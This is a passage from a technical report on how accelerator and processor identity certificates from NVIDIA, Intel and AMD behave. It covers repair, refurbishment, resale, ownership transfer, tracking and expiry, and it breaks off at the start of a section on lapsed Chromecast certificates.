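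A DICE chip certifies its own new keys, whereas an Intel processor needs a certificate from Intel for each version. This takes more work, but it prevents an old version's key from certifying a new one. If an attacker used a security hole in version 5 to steal that version's key, the key's certificate would still list version 5, and verifiers could refuse anything below 6.

Certificates for multi-processor machines also contain a flag showing whether Intel's registration service has kept a copy of the platform's root keys. The copy presumably lets Intel derive the keys for later versions without contacting the machine. Chip makers face the same trade-off when they keep copies of injected secrets.

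Intel also signs the information that verifiers use to check whether version numbers are up to date. It uses a separate signing key, which the SGX Root CA certifies directly. Intel therefore uses one root for both machine identities and reference data, whereas NVIDIA's verifier uses a separate chain for each.

### AMD's two kinds of leaf

Gu and colleagues tested the H100 with AMD processors that have SEV-SNP, AMD's protected mode for virtual machines. AMD has a separate root for each generation of its server processors. The root key, called the AMD Root Key (ARK), signs a certificate for an intermediate key, the AMD SEV Key (ASK). The ASK signs the certificates for individual chips.

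The chip's key is the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). The processor derives it from a secret unique to the chip and the versions of its security firmware and microcode, so a firmware update leads to a new VCEK and certificate, much as it does on Intel processors. Unlike Intel's PCK, the VCEK signs attestation reports directly.

To check a report, the verifier reads the chip's identifier and the version numbers from it and requests the matching certificate from AMD's Key Distribution Service. The operator can also keep a copy of the certificate and supply it with the report, so the verifier doesn't have to ask AMD about every machine. The operator can't substitute a fake certificate because it can't forge AMD's signature.

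The VCEK reveals which processor a customer is using, so customers could compare records and work out how many machines a cloud company has or when it moves their work between them. AMD offers a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) for cloud companies that may not want this. A company enrols with AMD, whose service keeps a secret seed for that company. The company loads the encrypted seed into its processors, and each processor derives the VLEK from the seed and its own firmware versions. Amazon's cloud uses VLEKs for its SEV-SNP virtual machines.

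AMD, not the cloud company, signs the VLEK certificate, using a different intermediate under the same root. The certificate names the cloud company instead of the chip that a VCEK certificate would identify. A customer can check that a genuine AMD processor at that company signed the report, but the certificate doesn't reveal which one.

Sharing a VLEK seed across processors protects the cloud company's privacy but makes certificates less useful for tracking hardware. An export official who collected VLEK certificates from a data centre couldn't use them to count the processors there. The shared seed also makes theft more damaging. Someone who extracted a VCEK could impersonate one chip at one firmware version, whereas someone who obtained a VLEK seed could sign reports that appeared to come from any of the company's processors.

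### Accelerators from other companies

AMD also makes accelerators, and Google and Amazon design their own for their clouds. Using the same hardware design wouldn't give these companies a common root. If Google and AMD both built Caliptra into an accelerator, each would still sign with its own CA, so a verifier would need both companies' roots and lists of approved firmware to check the two chips.

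Amazon has its own attestation root for Nitro, the system that isolates virtual machines on its servers. A certificate under that root authenticates an enclave, an isolated environment that a customer sets up inside a rented machine. It doesn't identify a particular accelerator. Amazon also operates the hardware, so its signature is less useful to a customer who wants protection from the operator.

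A Chinese manufacturer such as Huawei could certify its accelerators using the same cryptographic methods. But a verifier with only NVIDIA's, Intel's and AMD's root certificates would reject a genuine Huawei chip just as it would a forgery. The verifier's operator decides which root certificates to install, and therefore which companies to trust.

### The chains compared

| Hardware | Who owns the root | What the leaf identifies | How a verifier gets the chain | Can owners add certificates? |
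|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | NVIDIA | One GPU with its current firmware | Two certificates from the GPU and two from the driver, plus the verifier's own root | Gu and colleagues describe only NVIDIA's chain |
| NVIDIA ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 | NVIDIA | One device with its current firmware | From slot 0 of the device | Yes, in other slots |
| External roots of trust in a GB200 switch tray | NVIDIA | One security chip, which measures another component's firmware | Through the management controller or the switch's operating system | No |
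| TPM in the same tray | NVIDIA for the attestation key, the TPM's maker for the decryption key | One TPM | Through the switch's operating system | The TPM standard lets owners create and certify further keys |
| Intel processors (PCK) | Intel | One processor, or one multi-processor machine, at one security version | From Intel's online service or the operator's copy | Not in Intel's chain |
| AMD processors (VCEK) | AMD, with one root per generation | One processor at one firmware version | From AMD's online service or the operator's copy | Not in AMD's chain |
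| AMD processors (VLEK) | AMD, with one root per generation | A cloud company and a firmware version | Usually from the cloud company | Not in AMD's chain |

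## What happens to a chip's identity when hardware is repaired, returned or refurbished?

All of these certificate chains start from a key inside a chip, but technicians usually replace larger parts. A data-centre GPU comes on a board or module with its power circuitry, and a server holds several of these boards or modules. A repair can change the identity of one of these parts without changing the others.

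The device identity key stays with the die, and no workshop can move it to another one. A board has a serial number on its label and sometimes a second key in a separate security chip, such as the external root of trust on some H100 boards. A server has its maker's serial number, often a TPM with its own key, and a recorded list of its parts.

| Event | Keys that survive | Certificates | Records to change |
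|---|---|---|---|
| A technician replaces a GPU module | The server's keys and those of the other GPUs; the new GPU brings its own | Hold the old GPU's certificate while it is away; the new GPU already has one | The server's parts list and the owner's list of accepted keys |
| A workshop repairs the board around the same die | The GPU's key, but not the key of any security chip that the workshop replaced | Leave the GPU's certificate alone; revoke the certificate of a discarded security chip | The link between the board's label and the keys on it |
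| The manufacturer refurbishes and resells a returned unit | The GPU's factory key | Lift any hold; the old owner revokes certificates it issued itself | The owner and the repair history |
| The owner scraps the unit | None, if the chip has erased its secret | Revoke the certificate, above all if nobody can confirm the erasure | The chip's status, filed under its public key |

The table is an inference from how the keys work. It does not describe NVIDIA's or AMD's returns policy.

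Suppose a cloud company keeps a list of the eight GPU keys it expects in a server. GPU 5 fails and a technician fits a spare. The spare passes attestation because it has its own key and factory certificate, but it fails the company's check until someone adds its key to the list. Someone also has to delete the old key, or the company's systems would still accept GPU 5 as one of theirs if the manufacturer repaired it and sold it to another customer.

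A hold is a revocation that the issuer can later undo. A hold on a GPU's certificate would make the GPU fail attestation if it were stolen on the way to the workshop. Permanent revocation is a poor choice for a chip that may go back into service, because the manufacturer can't give it a new identity key. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* describes the device identity certificate as non-renewable.

If the manufacturer replaced a revoked Caliptra certificate with a new one for the same key, verifiers would reject the new one too, unless a different CA had signed it. A Caliptra certificate's serial number is a hash of the public key, so both certificates would have the same number, and revocation lists identify a certificate by its issuer and serial number.

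A board repair can also remove an accelerator's certificate but leave its key intact. If the certificate is stored in a flash memory chip on the board and a workshop replaces that chip, the accelerator can still sign reports but can no longer show who certified its key. CHIPS Alliance recommends that manufacturers store the certificate's signature in fuses and a template for the rest in the firmware, so that the accelerator can rebuild the exact certificate that the CA signed.

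### Checking which unit came back

A manufacturer needs to verify that a returned unit is the one it sold, or a customer could send in a counterfeit and receive a genuine replacement. The device identity key is well suited to this check.

A guide that Intel updated in November 2025 describes a version of this check for its Unique Platform ID, which is mainly a feature of business PCs. The computer's maker reads the ID before shipping and again when a customer returns the machine. The machine can also sign a challenge to prove that the ID is its own.

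The ID combines a number that the computer's maker chooses with a hash of a certificate that Intel put in the chip's fuses. The maker can change its number when it refurbishes a machine, but the hash stays the same. The maker must specify in Intel's update command whether the event is a repair or a repurposing. The chip counts refurbishments in fuses, and once the count reaches five, it can't be repurposed again.

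A similar counter on an accelerator would let a second-hand buyer see how many times the chip had been refurbished, which a certificate signed in the factory can't show. But the counter would include only the refurbishments that somebody chose to report.

### Intel's shared platform keys

Because a two-processor Intel server has a single Provisioning Certification Key, replacing either processor affects an identity that the other one shares.

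Intel explains that a server's processors generate random platform keys when the server first starts after assembly. Each processor encrypts a copy of these keys with its own hardware key. The BIOS, the server's start-up firmware, stores the encrypted copies, called key blobs, in flash memory and supplies them to the processors at later starts.

Intel has never seen the new keys, so the owner has to register the server. The processors produce a platform manifest, which contains a signature from each processor and the platform keys, encrypted so that only the registration service can read them. Intel checks the signatures against its database of the processors it made, and checks that it hasn't revoked any of those processors and that they can work together. It then issues certificates for the server. An unregistered server can still run SGX, but it can't pass remote attestation.

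Intel's *Services to Meet Today's Heightened Security Demands* lists SGX and TDX registration for selected Xeon E processors and for Xeon Scalable processors from the third generation.

Moving the same processors to different sockets doesn't change the identity, and neither does removing one. Adding or replacing a processor starts the following procedure:

1. The BIOS finds a processor without a matching key blob. It turns SGX off and writes a request that names the new processor.
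2. Software on the server sends the request to Intel.
3. Intel checks that it has a certificate for that processor at its current security version, that it hasn't revoked the certificate, and that the processor fits the registered server.
4. Intel signs a platform membership certificate containing the new processor's public key.
5. The software passes this certificate to the BIOS, and the server restarts.
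6. The existing processor checks the membership certificate. It then uses the public key in it to check a signature from the new processor.
7. The existing processor shares the platform keys, and the new one encrypts its own copy. The server starts with SGX on and keeps its old identity.

Intel doesn't check a signature on the request in step 2, because the BIOS writes the request and has no access to the processor's private key. Someone could therefore ask for a membership certificate for a processor they don't have. They would fail at step 6, where only the real processor can sign.

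The procedure needs a subscription key for Intel's service and an internet connection. Intel (2021) warns that it may not suit data centres that keep their servers offline, unless the owner can get an immediate answer from Intel some other way or install the certificate later. If Intel doesn't recognise the processor or has revoked it, the registration software stops, because retrying won't help.

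The alternative is a factory reset of SGX in the BIOS settings, which deletes the key blobs. The next time the server starts with SGX enabled, the processors generate new random platform keys and a new manifest, and the owner registers the server again. Intel treats the server as a new platform instance with its own identifier and certificates, even if none of its parts have changed. An owner can repeat the reset as often as necessary, and Intel suggests it for machines that are being repurposed.

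Programs in protected memory can "seal" data, which means encrypting it so that only the same machine can read it. The sealing keys depend on the platform keys, so the owner has to recover any sealed data before the reset. Any customer who kept a list of approved machines by their identifiers also has to replace that machine's entry after the reset.

If a server keeps its old identity after a technician replaces a processor, the platform keys stay the same and the old processor can still decrypt its own key blob. Someone with that processor and a copy of the blob might be able to start a second machine with the first one's identity, unless the BIOS's consistency checks prevented it. An owner who sells or returns a processor can avoid this problem by resetting the server it came from.

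Replacing the motherboard can also end the identity, even if the two processors stay the same, because the key blobs are stored in the old board's flash. Intel suggests that owners may want to keep a copy of the blobs in case the flash is erased. A stolen copy is of little use alone, since only the processor that encrypted a blob can decrypt it.

Owners who don't want Intel to store their platform keys must keep another file, the manifest, and submit it whenever they need a certificate, including after a security update. A repair team that loses the manifest may have to reset a working server.

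AMD's VCEK avoids the shared-key problem because each processor has its own. An operator that uses VLEKs instead has to load its seed into the replacement processor.

### Debug and return states

Engineers diagnosing a failed chip need access that a chip in service normally blocks. They can use a debug port to read memory and run their own code. If the identity key were still accessible, an engineer could copy it before returning the chip to the customer.

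Chip makers deal with this by building in a return state, usually called RMA after "return material authorisation". OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, has a particularly strict one. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* sets out the conditions for a chip in service:

- The person making the change needs a secret token that is different for every chip and that the chip's maker controls.
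- The hardware erases the owner's data and code from flash, and confirms the erasure, before the chip can change state.
- The chip includes its current state when it derives its keys, so in the return state it can't calculate the keys it had in service.
- The change is permanent, because fuses record it.

In the third condition, as when new firmware changes a DICE key, the device secret is still in the fuses, but the calculation gives a different result.

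This also limits the chip's maker, which holds the tokens and could otherwise put a customer's chip into the return state and sign as if it were that customer's device. Owners who don't want to rely on these protections can buy chips in a variant of the production state from which the return state is unreachable, but the maker then can't fully diagnose those chips if they fail.

Caliptra also has a return state, which CHIPS Alliance describes as the end of the chip's working life. For lesser faults, Caliptra offers a temporary debug mode. To open it on a production chip, an engineer has to pass a signature check against public keys that the manufacturer put in the fuses. The chip clears its stored keys before it opens the debug port, and replaces the device secret with a publicly known debug value. Anyone can calculate the keys derived from that value, and the manufacturer's certificate doesn't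 match them, so the chip can't prove its original identity. After a complete restart, it reads its real secret again and regains that identity.

OpenTitan's designers rejected temporary debugging of production chips as too dangerous, because an outsider could take over the device without its processor detecting it. OpenTitan and Caliptra may differ on this partly because of cost. A security chip like OpenTitan's can be a small part on a board, whereas Caliptra sits inside the accelerator or processor, so a permanent return state would mean writing off the whole chip each time an engineer wanted to debug it.

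A refurbished accelerator built on Caliptra should therefore never have been in the return state. A buyer can check that debugging is off now, because Caliptra records this in the certificates it generates at start-up. These certificates describe only the current state, so they wouldn't show that someone opened the debug port last month.

Neither the cleared keys nor the debug value protects a chip if someone can read its fuses. An owner can program random numbers into the fuses behind Caliptra's local identity key, which can keep the key from a thief who copied the device secret in the factory. But a chip sent back for repair contains both the device secret and the random numbers, and CHIPS Alliance warns that the scheme doesn't protect against someone who copies the fuses at that point.

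The owner could program another number when the chip returns, which gives the chip a new local identity key. Caliptra 2.1 has only two slots for these numbers, and a second-hand buyer may find both already in use.

### Scrapping a chip

OpenTitan and Caliptra both have a final scrap state. Only one port works on an OpenTitan chip in this state, and a recycler can use it to read the state and confirm that the scrap command worked. The command doesn't require the owner's consent, so someone who gained access to a working OpenTitan chip could use it for sabotage.

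A Caliptra chip erases the secrets in its fuses when it enters the scrap state. This feature is recent. CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists it among those documented in the April 2025 release candidate, and published the final version 2.1 that October.

A badly damaged chip may not be able to run the command. Its fuses keep their contents without power, and a laboratory with the right equipment might read them, so a GPU that won't start can still contain a usable identity. The owner would have to physically destroy the die, and the manufacturer should revoke the certificate in case the owner doesn't. Revocation does no harm here, because the chip won't need to pass attestation again.

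### Repair outside the manufacturer's records

All of this depends on somebody telling the manufacturer about the repair, and some owners have good reason not to. In July 2025, Reuters reported that about a dozen small companies in China specialised in repairing NVIDIA AI chips, mostly H100s, that the United States bans from sale there. One firm in Shenzhen was repairing up to 500 a month.

If a repair workshop replaces a failed power component, the GPU keeps its key and certificate and should pass attestation as before. NVIDIA's records would still show the chip's last known location, perhaps with the original buyer in another country.

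Suppose instead that the workshop takes a working die off a burnt board and solders it to a board whose own GPU has failed. The board's label still identifies the failed GPU, so an inspector who looked up the label would get that GPU's history. If the inspector challenged the chip and gave NVIDIA the public key, which belongs to the transplanted die, NVIDIA could look up where it had sent that die, as long as its factory records were right.

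The dead GPU's certificate also stays valid because nobody reports the failure. An estimate of working accelerators based on unrevoked certificates would include that GPU, along with every other one that failed without NVIDIA knowing.

An unofficial workshop would probably find it harder to steal keys than an official one. If NVIDIA protects its return state with a separate token for each chip, as OpenTitan does, a workshop in Shenzhen wouldn't have the tokens. It could replace memory and power components, but it would have to attack the fuses directly to extract the identity key.

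## How does a chip's identity pass to a new owner?

A chip's factory certificate doesn't name an owner, so the manufacturer has nothing to update when the chip is sold. A buyer who challenges a used accelerator to prove its identity gets the same result as the seller did, that the chip is genuine.

A sale affects only what the owners have added. A cloud company may have issued its own certificate for one of the chip's keys, installed a key that controls which firmware the chip runs, and put the chip on its list of trusted machines. The seller has to undo all this, and the buyer then has to set up its own certificate, firmware key and list entry.

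### How an owner issues its own certificate

The Open Compute Project has a draft procedure for owner certificates, with contributors from AMD, Broadcom, Google and NVIDIA. It suits an operator that buys chips from several manufacturers, each with its own root. If the operator certifies every chip under its own CA on arrival, its verifiers need only one root, and they have some protection if somebody later breaks into a manufacturer's CA. The procedure goes like this:

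1. The owner asks the chip which identity keys it has and what each one depends on, and picks one to certify.
2. The owner asks for a signing request for that key. It sends a 32-byte nonce and the number of a certificate slot, normally slot 0, which holds the manufacturer's chain.
3. The chip puts the signing request in an envelope with the nonce and a list of what the key depends on. It signs the envelope with an attestation key that the chain in the chosen slot vouches for.
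4. The owner checks the nonce and follows the chain to the manufacturer's root.
5. The owner's CA signs a certificate for the key, and the owner writes it into a spare slot.
6. Verifiers name the slot they want, and the chip sends that certificate with its attestation report.

The envelope stops anyone from getting a certificate for a key made on a laptop, because a laptop has no attestation key that traces back to the manufacturer. Some chips have keys they can't use to sign requests, so the draft lets them fill the request's signature field with zeros and rely on the envelope instead.

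A buyer of used hardware should use slot 0 in step 2. If it used a slot the seller had filled, it would be relying on the seller's CA to confirm that the chip was genuine.

Much of this is still a plan. The draft's sections on steps 1, 5 and 6 are mostly notes on work still to be done, so the draft has no rule yet for who may overwrite a filled slot. It also does not cover revocation.

### Deactivation and revocation

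The owner's choice of key in step 1 determines how long the certificate keeps working. In a Caliptra chip, the device identity key never changes, while the local identity key changes if an owner programs a new random number into the owner fuses. CHIPS Alliance allows owners to program these fuses after manufacture unless the factory has locked them. The first-firmware key depends on all of this, as well as the firmware and the owner's settings.

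In an example from the Open Compute Project, a tenant leases a chip from a data centre and certifies the chip's first-firmware key. This commits the operator to the firmware and settings that the tenant has checked, because changing either gives the chip a new key and so deactivates the tenant's certificate.

Suppose the tenant issues the certificate on Monday, the operator installs different firmware on Wednesday, and the original firmware is back by Friday. The certificate fails on Wednesday and Thursday, then works again on Friday without any action by the tenant. If the tenant ran no checks in between, it has no sign that the firmware changed.

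Revocation, by contrast, stays in effect whatever the chip calculates. The difference matters at a sale because a seller might assume that its certificate will stop working once the buyer changes the settings.

| Key the seller certified | What deactivates the certificate | Can it start working again? |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | Nothing, while the chip works | It never stopped |
| Local identity key | The buyer programs a new number into the owner fuses | No, because nobody can restore the fuses |
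| First-firmware key | New first firmware, debug settings or owner's firmware key | Yes, if someone restores all of them |

A buyer may be able to restore the settings without the seller's help. The first-firmware key depends on the public half of the seller's firmware key, which isn't secret. A buyer who installed that public key and ran the seller's signed firmware should get the old first-firmware key back, as long as nobody had reprogrammed the owner fuses. The seller's systems would then accept a chip that sits in someone else's building. The seller therefore has to revoke its certificate for the chip, whichever key it chose.

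### A sale, step by step

Control over firmware passes to a new owner separately from the chip's identity. The Open Compute Project has proposed a method for this called Device Ownership Transfer, which CHIPS Alliance has adopted for Caliptra. The owner installs a public key used to check firmware and a second public key, the locking key. To release the chip later, the owner needs the locking key's private half.

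CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* explains how Caliptra can keep these two keys in ordinary flash memory without trusting the flash. It seals them with an HMAC, and the key for the HMAC is

$$K_n = \mathrm{KDF}(R, n)$$

Here $R$ is a secret unique to the chip, $n$ is a counter in the fuses, and KDF is a function that derives a key from other values. The counter can only go up. It is odd when an owner has locked the chip and even when none has.

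Suppose the seller locked a new chip, which moved the counter from 0 to 1. The sale would go roughly like this:

1. The seller revokes the certificate it issued and deletes the chip's keys from its lists.
2. The seller signs a challenge from the chip with its locking key. The chip moves the counter to 2 and erases the stored settings.
3. The seller switches the power off and on, which clears the last copy of its firmware key. The chip goes back to trusting the manufacturer's firmware keys.
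4. The buyer challenges the chip through slot 0, checks the manufacturer's chain and compares the chip's public key with the one in the sales contract.
5. The buyer programs the owner fuses, if any are free, then installs its own firmware key and locks the chip. The counter moves to 3.
6. The buyer asks for a signing request, issues its own certificate and stores it in a spare slot.

The chip now accepts only settings sealed with $K_3$, so it would reject any copy the seller kept of its old settings, which were sealed with $K_1$. Each owner who locks and releases the chip uses two bits of the counter, so the size of the fuse array limits how many times the chip can be sold this way.

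The buyer should leave the certificate until last, because step 5 changes some of the keys. If the buyer certified the first-firmware key before installing its own firmware key, the installation would deactivate the new certificate. Under the proposal, the chip also returns to the manufacturer's minimum firmware version, so a buyer that wants to block older firmware has to set its own minimum again.

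Between steps 3 and 5, the chip will accept the first person who installs a key as its owner, and that could be someone at the shipping company. Neither the manufacturer nor the seller names the next owner. The designers chose this because getting approval for every transfer would be too much work for companies with very large fleets. They recommend that attestation reports list the installed owner keys, so that a buyer can spot a stranger's key on a delivered chip.

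### When the seller is bankrupt or won't cooperate

If the seller skips step 2, the buyer gets a locked chip that will run only firmware signed with the seller's key. The buyer could probably keep using the installed firmware but couldn't install the manufacturer's next security fix, so the chip would fail attestation once verifiers stopped accepting the old version. The proposal also allows the seller to lock the chip without a firmware key. In that case, the buyer could run the manufacturer's firmware as usual but couldn't install its own firmware key.

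A bankrupt company may have lost its locking key, or its staff may have left without unlocking the hardware. In either case, the manufacturer can help. CHIPS Alliance's *DOT I3C Recovery Protocol* describes an override in which the manufacturer uses its own key to sign a challenge from the chip. The chip then burns a fuse and replaces the owner's settings with empty ones. The Open Compute Project intends this override for chips that come back for repair.

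An owner might not want the manufacturer to have this power, because the manufacturer could also use it on a stolen chip that a thief sent in. The proposal lets manufacturers offer owners a way to switch the override off. If the owner then loses its locking key, nobody can release the chip, which the designers warn could make repairs expensive. A buyer therefore needs to know whether the chip is locked and whether the override is still on.

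The override doesn't revoke the seller's certificates, and if the seller has closed, nobody else can revoke them. A liquidator might sell 500 accelerators to one buyer and the bankrupt company's software and network to another. If that software still trusts the old CA, it could accept the accelerators as part of the network until their certificates expire. The second buyer has to stop trusting the old CA and enrol the machines it received.

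OpenTitan's draft protocol, which lists resale of used equipment as one purpose, handles the next owner differently. *Ownership Transfer* requires either the chip's maker or the previous owner to endorse the new owner's keys. This prevents a stranger from claiming the chip, but a buyer from a bankrupt seller needs the maker's endorsement.

OpenTitan chips also have separate identities for the maker and the owner. According to OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, the maker's identity is created at manufacture, and the chip generates a new owner identity at each transfer. The maker's identity certifies the owner identity, and the new owner's CA can certify it as well. In Caliptra, by contrast, the local identity key changes only if somebody programs the fuses.

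Resale would be even harder for a chip that a manufacturer built for a single cloud company, if that company had signed the first certificate. A buyer would have no manufacturer's certificate to start from in step 4 and would have to trust the cloud company's CA.

### Intel's signed statements of ownership

Owner certificates mostly help the owner's own systems, but an outside customer wants to know whether the machine belongs to the company that claims to run it. Flashbots, which runs services inside TEEs, explains that someone with physical access to a server can break a TEE's protection, for instance by inserting a device between the processor and its memory. A genuine processor is therefore much less safe with a careless owner than in a guarded data centre, and attestation alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

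Intel handles changes of ownership with the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed file that links a single machine's platform instance identifier to the name of an owner, preferably an internet domain that the owner controls. Each endorsement has a start date and an end date. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a working draft dated 23 July, sets out the format.

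Intel doesn't sign these files. The owner does, or a cloud company or fleet manager on the owner's behalf. A verifier uses one as follows:

1. It checks the file's signature and follows the signer's certificates to a root that the relying party has chosen to trust for this purpose.
2. It checks that the present date falls within the validity of both the file and the certificates.
3. It compares the identifier in the file with the one in the machine's attestation evidence, byte for byte.
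4. If they match, it adds the owner's name to its result and should also report who signed the file.

The verifier doesn't judge the owner's name, so even if a file correctly links a machine to "csp.example", the relying party must still decide whether it wants its data there. The relying party also has to find a source for the signer's root, because the draft sets up no central body to decide which signers may sign for which owners. Without that step, anyone could sign a file stating that their own server belonged to a well-known cloud company.

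The draft has no way to revoke a single endorsement. Endorsements made with Intel's tool last five years by default, and the one in the draft's example is valid from 2 June 2026 to 2 June 2031. If the owner in that example sold the server in 2027 and did nothing else, the endorsement would still name the seller as owner until it expired, even though the buyer had physical control.

Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter-lived endorsements and an SGX factory reset whenever a machine changes hands. The reset gives the machine a new identifier that no old endorsement matches. Issuers can also use a separate intermediate CA for each fleet or batch and revoke that CA, but this cancels every endorsement in the group, including those for machines they still own.

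All of this depends on the seller's diligence. The buyer can also do the reset, but a buyer who wants to pretend the machine still belongs to the seller has no reason to. An endorsement covers the processor platform but not the GPUs in the server, so the owner could sell the GPUs and keep a valid endorsement for the machine they came from.

Intel has released the first tools as open-source code. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Intel forum moderator Benny_Intel announced a first version of the generator that could only extract identifiers, and said installable packages would follow. By July, the draft by Bronk and colleagues listed a generator that also builds and signs endorsements, and an evaluator that checks them against a machine's evidence.

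### Google's public host registry

Google already runs a simpler system. *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* shows customers how to check that a protected virtual machine runs on one of Google's hosts. The verifier takes a 32-character identifier from the processor's Intel certificate and looks for a file with that name in a public registry. In Google's example, the file contains the region "us-central1" and the time Google last provisioned the host's attestation certificates, in February 2026.

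This shows that Google claims the host. A second check ties the attestation to the customer's own virtual machine. Google puts a hash of the project number, zone and machine number into the report that the processor signs, and the customer recalculates the hash and compares the two. The hashes would differ if the report came from another customer's machine.

Google could end its claim to a host by deleting the file, which would take effect at the next lookup, whereas the buyer of a server could keep an Intel endorsement file and present it for years. But the guide gives no rule for when Google removes a retired host from the registry, and a customer who finds no file can't tell a fake machine from a new one that Google hasn't listed. The region is also Google's own statement, not a measurement of the machine's location.

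Flashbots has added the lookup to its verification software because the lookup works today. Flashbots would still prefer Intel's endorsements, since any hosting company could issue them, while the registry covers only Google.

### Ownership vouchers and the manufacturer's approval

Makers of ordinary networked devices have dealt with the same problem for longer. A new camera or router must recognise its rightful owner when it first connects. The FIDO Alliance (2020), an industry group, describes FIDO Device Onboard as a record of ownership that starts at manufacture and covers each transfer until the device enters service.

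A voucher records each change of owner. The manufacturer signs an entry that names the first buyer's public key, the first buyer signs one that names the next buyer's key, and so on. The device accepts whoever holds the last key in the sequence. The manufacturer doesn't have to approve later sales, but if any seller doesn't sign, the sequence breaks. The device can look for its owner through a server on the local network, so this can work in a data centre without an internet connection.

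BRSKI (IETF RFC 8995) gives the manufacturer a larger role. A device accepts a new network only after it receives a voucher for that network, normally from a service that its manufacturer runs. The manufacturer can approve every request automatically and keep a log, or it can require proof of purchase and refuse requests that lack it. A seller's bankruptcy matters less in this system, but if the manufacturer goes bankrupt, there may be nobody left to approve the next owner.

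Intel already uses signed ownership vouchers in business PCs, starting with its Panther Lake processors. The vouchers authorise a company to set up remote management without sending someone to configure each machine, and they rely on a root CA and a cloud service that tracks ownership.

If the manufacturer had to approve each transfer of an accelerator, stolen chips would be hard to sell, and the manufacturer would learn of resales it currently can't see. It could also refuse a buyer who lacked an export licence. But a company that sells new chips would then control the market in used ones. It could refuse, delay or charge for transfers, and owners could reasonably expect lower prices for hardware they couldn't freely resell.

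Approval would also work only if the chip refused to run without it. H100s that reached China against US rules work there without NVIDIA's consent. Even a strict system would track the chip's registered owner and not its user, so an owner could rent out the chip, or sell the subsidiary that owned it, without asking for a voucher. Device Ownership Transfer seems a better fit for ordinary sales between data centres, with the manufacturer's override for cases where the seller has disappeared.

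### The privacy cost of a permanent identifier

A device identity key that stays the same through every sale also lets people track the hardware. Anyone who has attested a chip can keep its public key and recognise the chip later. If a seller rented time at a competitor's data centre and recognised a GPU it used to own, it would learn where the competitor buys its hardware.

Ownership records link these identifiers to named owners. Bronk and colleagues warn that an endorsement reveals a machine's owner to everyone who receives the file. Google's registry reveals less, because an outsider has to know an identifier before looking it up. Each identifier has 32 hexadecimal characters, which gives $16^{32}$ possibilities (about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$), so nobody could list Google's hosts by guessing. Someone who has already attested a host can still find out that it is Google's and which region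 it is in.

Owners can limit the tracking on some hardware. An Intel server gets a new instance identifier with each factory reset. On a Caliptra chip, an owner could certify the local identity key and show outsiders only that certificate. If the next owner reprogrammed the fuses and did the same, the two sets of customers would see unrelated keys. The factory certificate would still link the keys, so both owners would need to withhold it from customers, who would then have to trust the owner's word that the chip was genuine.

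## How long should a chip's certificate last, and what happens when one expires?

A chip's factory certificate keeps the dates the manufacturer set, whoever owns the chip. Every X.509 certificate has a start date and an end date, and a strict verifier rejects it outside that period. For a chip, the end date is a guess about the hardware's working life. If a manufacturer allowed five years and an accelerator spent one year in a warehouse and six in a data centre, it would fail attestation for its last two years even if the hardware still worked properly.

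A manufacturer can avoid this by issuing a certificate that effectively never expires. For devices that need one certificate for life, the internet's certificate rules, by Cooper and colleagues, have the signer set the expiry date to the last second of the year 9999, which by convention means "no expiry". IEEE 802.1AR, a standard for the identities of networked devices, recommends the same date for the certificate that a manufacturer installs.

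The drawback of an end date in the year 9999 is that trust can be withdrawn only by revoking the certificate. An earlier end date would stop a stolen key from working even if nobody had noticed the theft, because a verifier needs only a clock to enforce it. Without one, a stolen key keeps working indefinitely with any verifier that doesn't check for revocation.

An issuer may drop a revoked certificate from its revocation list once the certificate expires, but one valid until the year 9999 has to stay on the list. The manufacturer must therefore keep publishing the list, and protecting the keys that sign it, for as long as anyone relies on the chips. The signature algorithm has to stay secure for that long too.

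### The periods that manufacturers chose

| Certificate | Valid until, or for how long |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA Blackwell GPU, identity chain | End of 9999 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell, chain for a driver's reference file | December 2027 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell, chain for a VBIOS reference file | October 2027 |
| NVIDIA H100, revocation server for reference files | 31 October 2026 |
| Intel root | End of 2049 |
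| Intel Platform CA and Processor CA | About 15 years |
| Intel PCK (the processor's certificate) | About 7 years |
| Intel certificate for signing version data | About 7 years |
| AMD root and intermediate for Milan processors | October 2045 |
| AMD VCEK (the processor's certificate) | 7 years |

The three Blackwell dates come from Intel's published sample result. The sample gives one date for the whole identity chain, so it doesn't show whether every certificate in the chain has the same date.

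The Intel periods are the ones Intel specified in 2020. The root certificate expires at the last second that X.509's older two-digit year format can express, which is probably why Intel picked that date. A 15-year CA can issue 7-year PCK certificates for only about its first eight years if none of them is to outlast the CA. After that, Intel needs a new CA or a new certificate for the old one.

AMD and Intel can let a processor's certificate expire because they distribute these certificates online and can sign a new one for the same key without touching the processor. An H100 supplies its own identity certificate, so NVIDIA would have to replace the certificate on every GPU in the field if they expired. An expiry date in 9999 avoids this. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) records that AMD also added a one-day margin to the start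 date of each VCEK certificate, presumably so that a verifier with a slow clock wouldn't reject a new one.

A chip with a permanent identity can still depend on certificates that expire, such as the one for NVIDIA's revocation server. The server signs each answer about a certificate's status, and verifiers check that signature with the server's own certificate. The certificate in NVIDIA's documentation is valid from 31 October 2023 to 31 October 2026. An intermediate certificate authority in the chain for approved firmware values issued it, so it covers answers about the reference files that list those values, not about the GPU's identity. If it expired without a replacement, a strict verifier would have no acceptable answer about those files, and H100s would fail attestation even though nothing in them had changed.

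The short validity period limits how long someone who stole the server's key could misuse it. The certificate contains an extension that exempts it from checks on whether NVIDIA has revoked it, since verifiers would otherwise have to ask the server about its own certificate. A thief could therefore keep answering "good" for revoked certificates until the server's certificate expires.

It isn't clear whether NVIDIA has replaced this certificate. The documentation still showed it in November 2025, but in a sample response from September 2024, so the live server may now use a different one. Anyone can check by querying the server and reading the certificate it returns. NVIDIA can replace the certificate on its own server, without updating any GPU.

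### The Chromecasts that stopped working

In 2025, Google let a supporting certificate of this kind lapse for its Chromecast, a small device that plugs into a television and plays video from a phone or browser. Apps check that a Chromecast is genuine through a certificate chain, much as a verifier checks a GPU.

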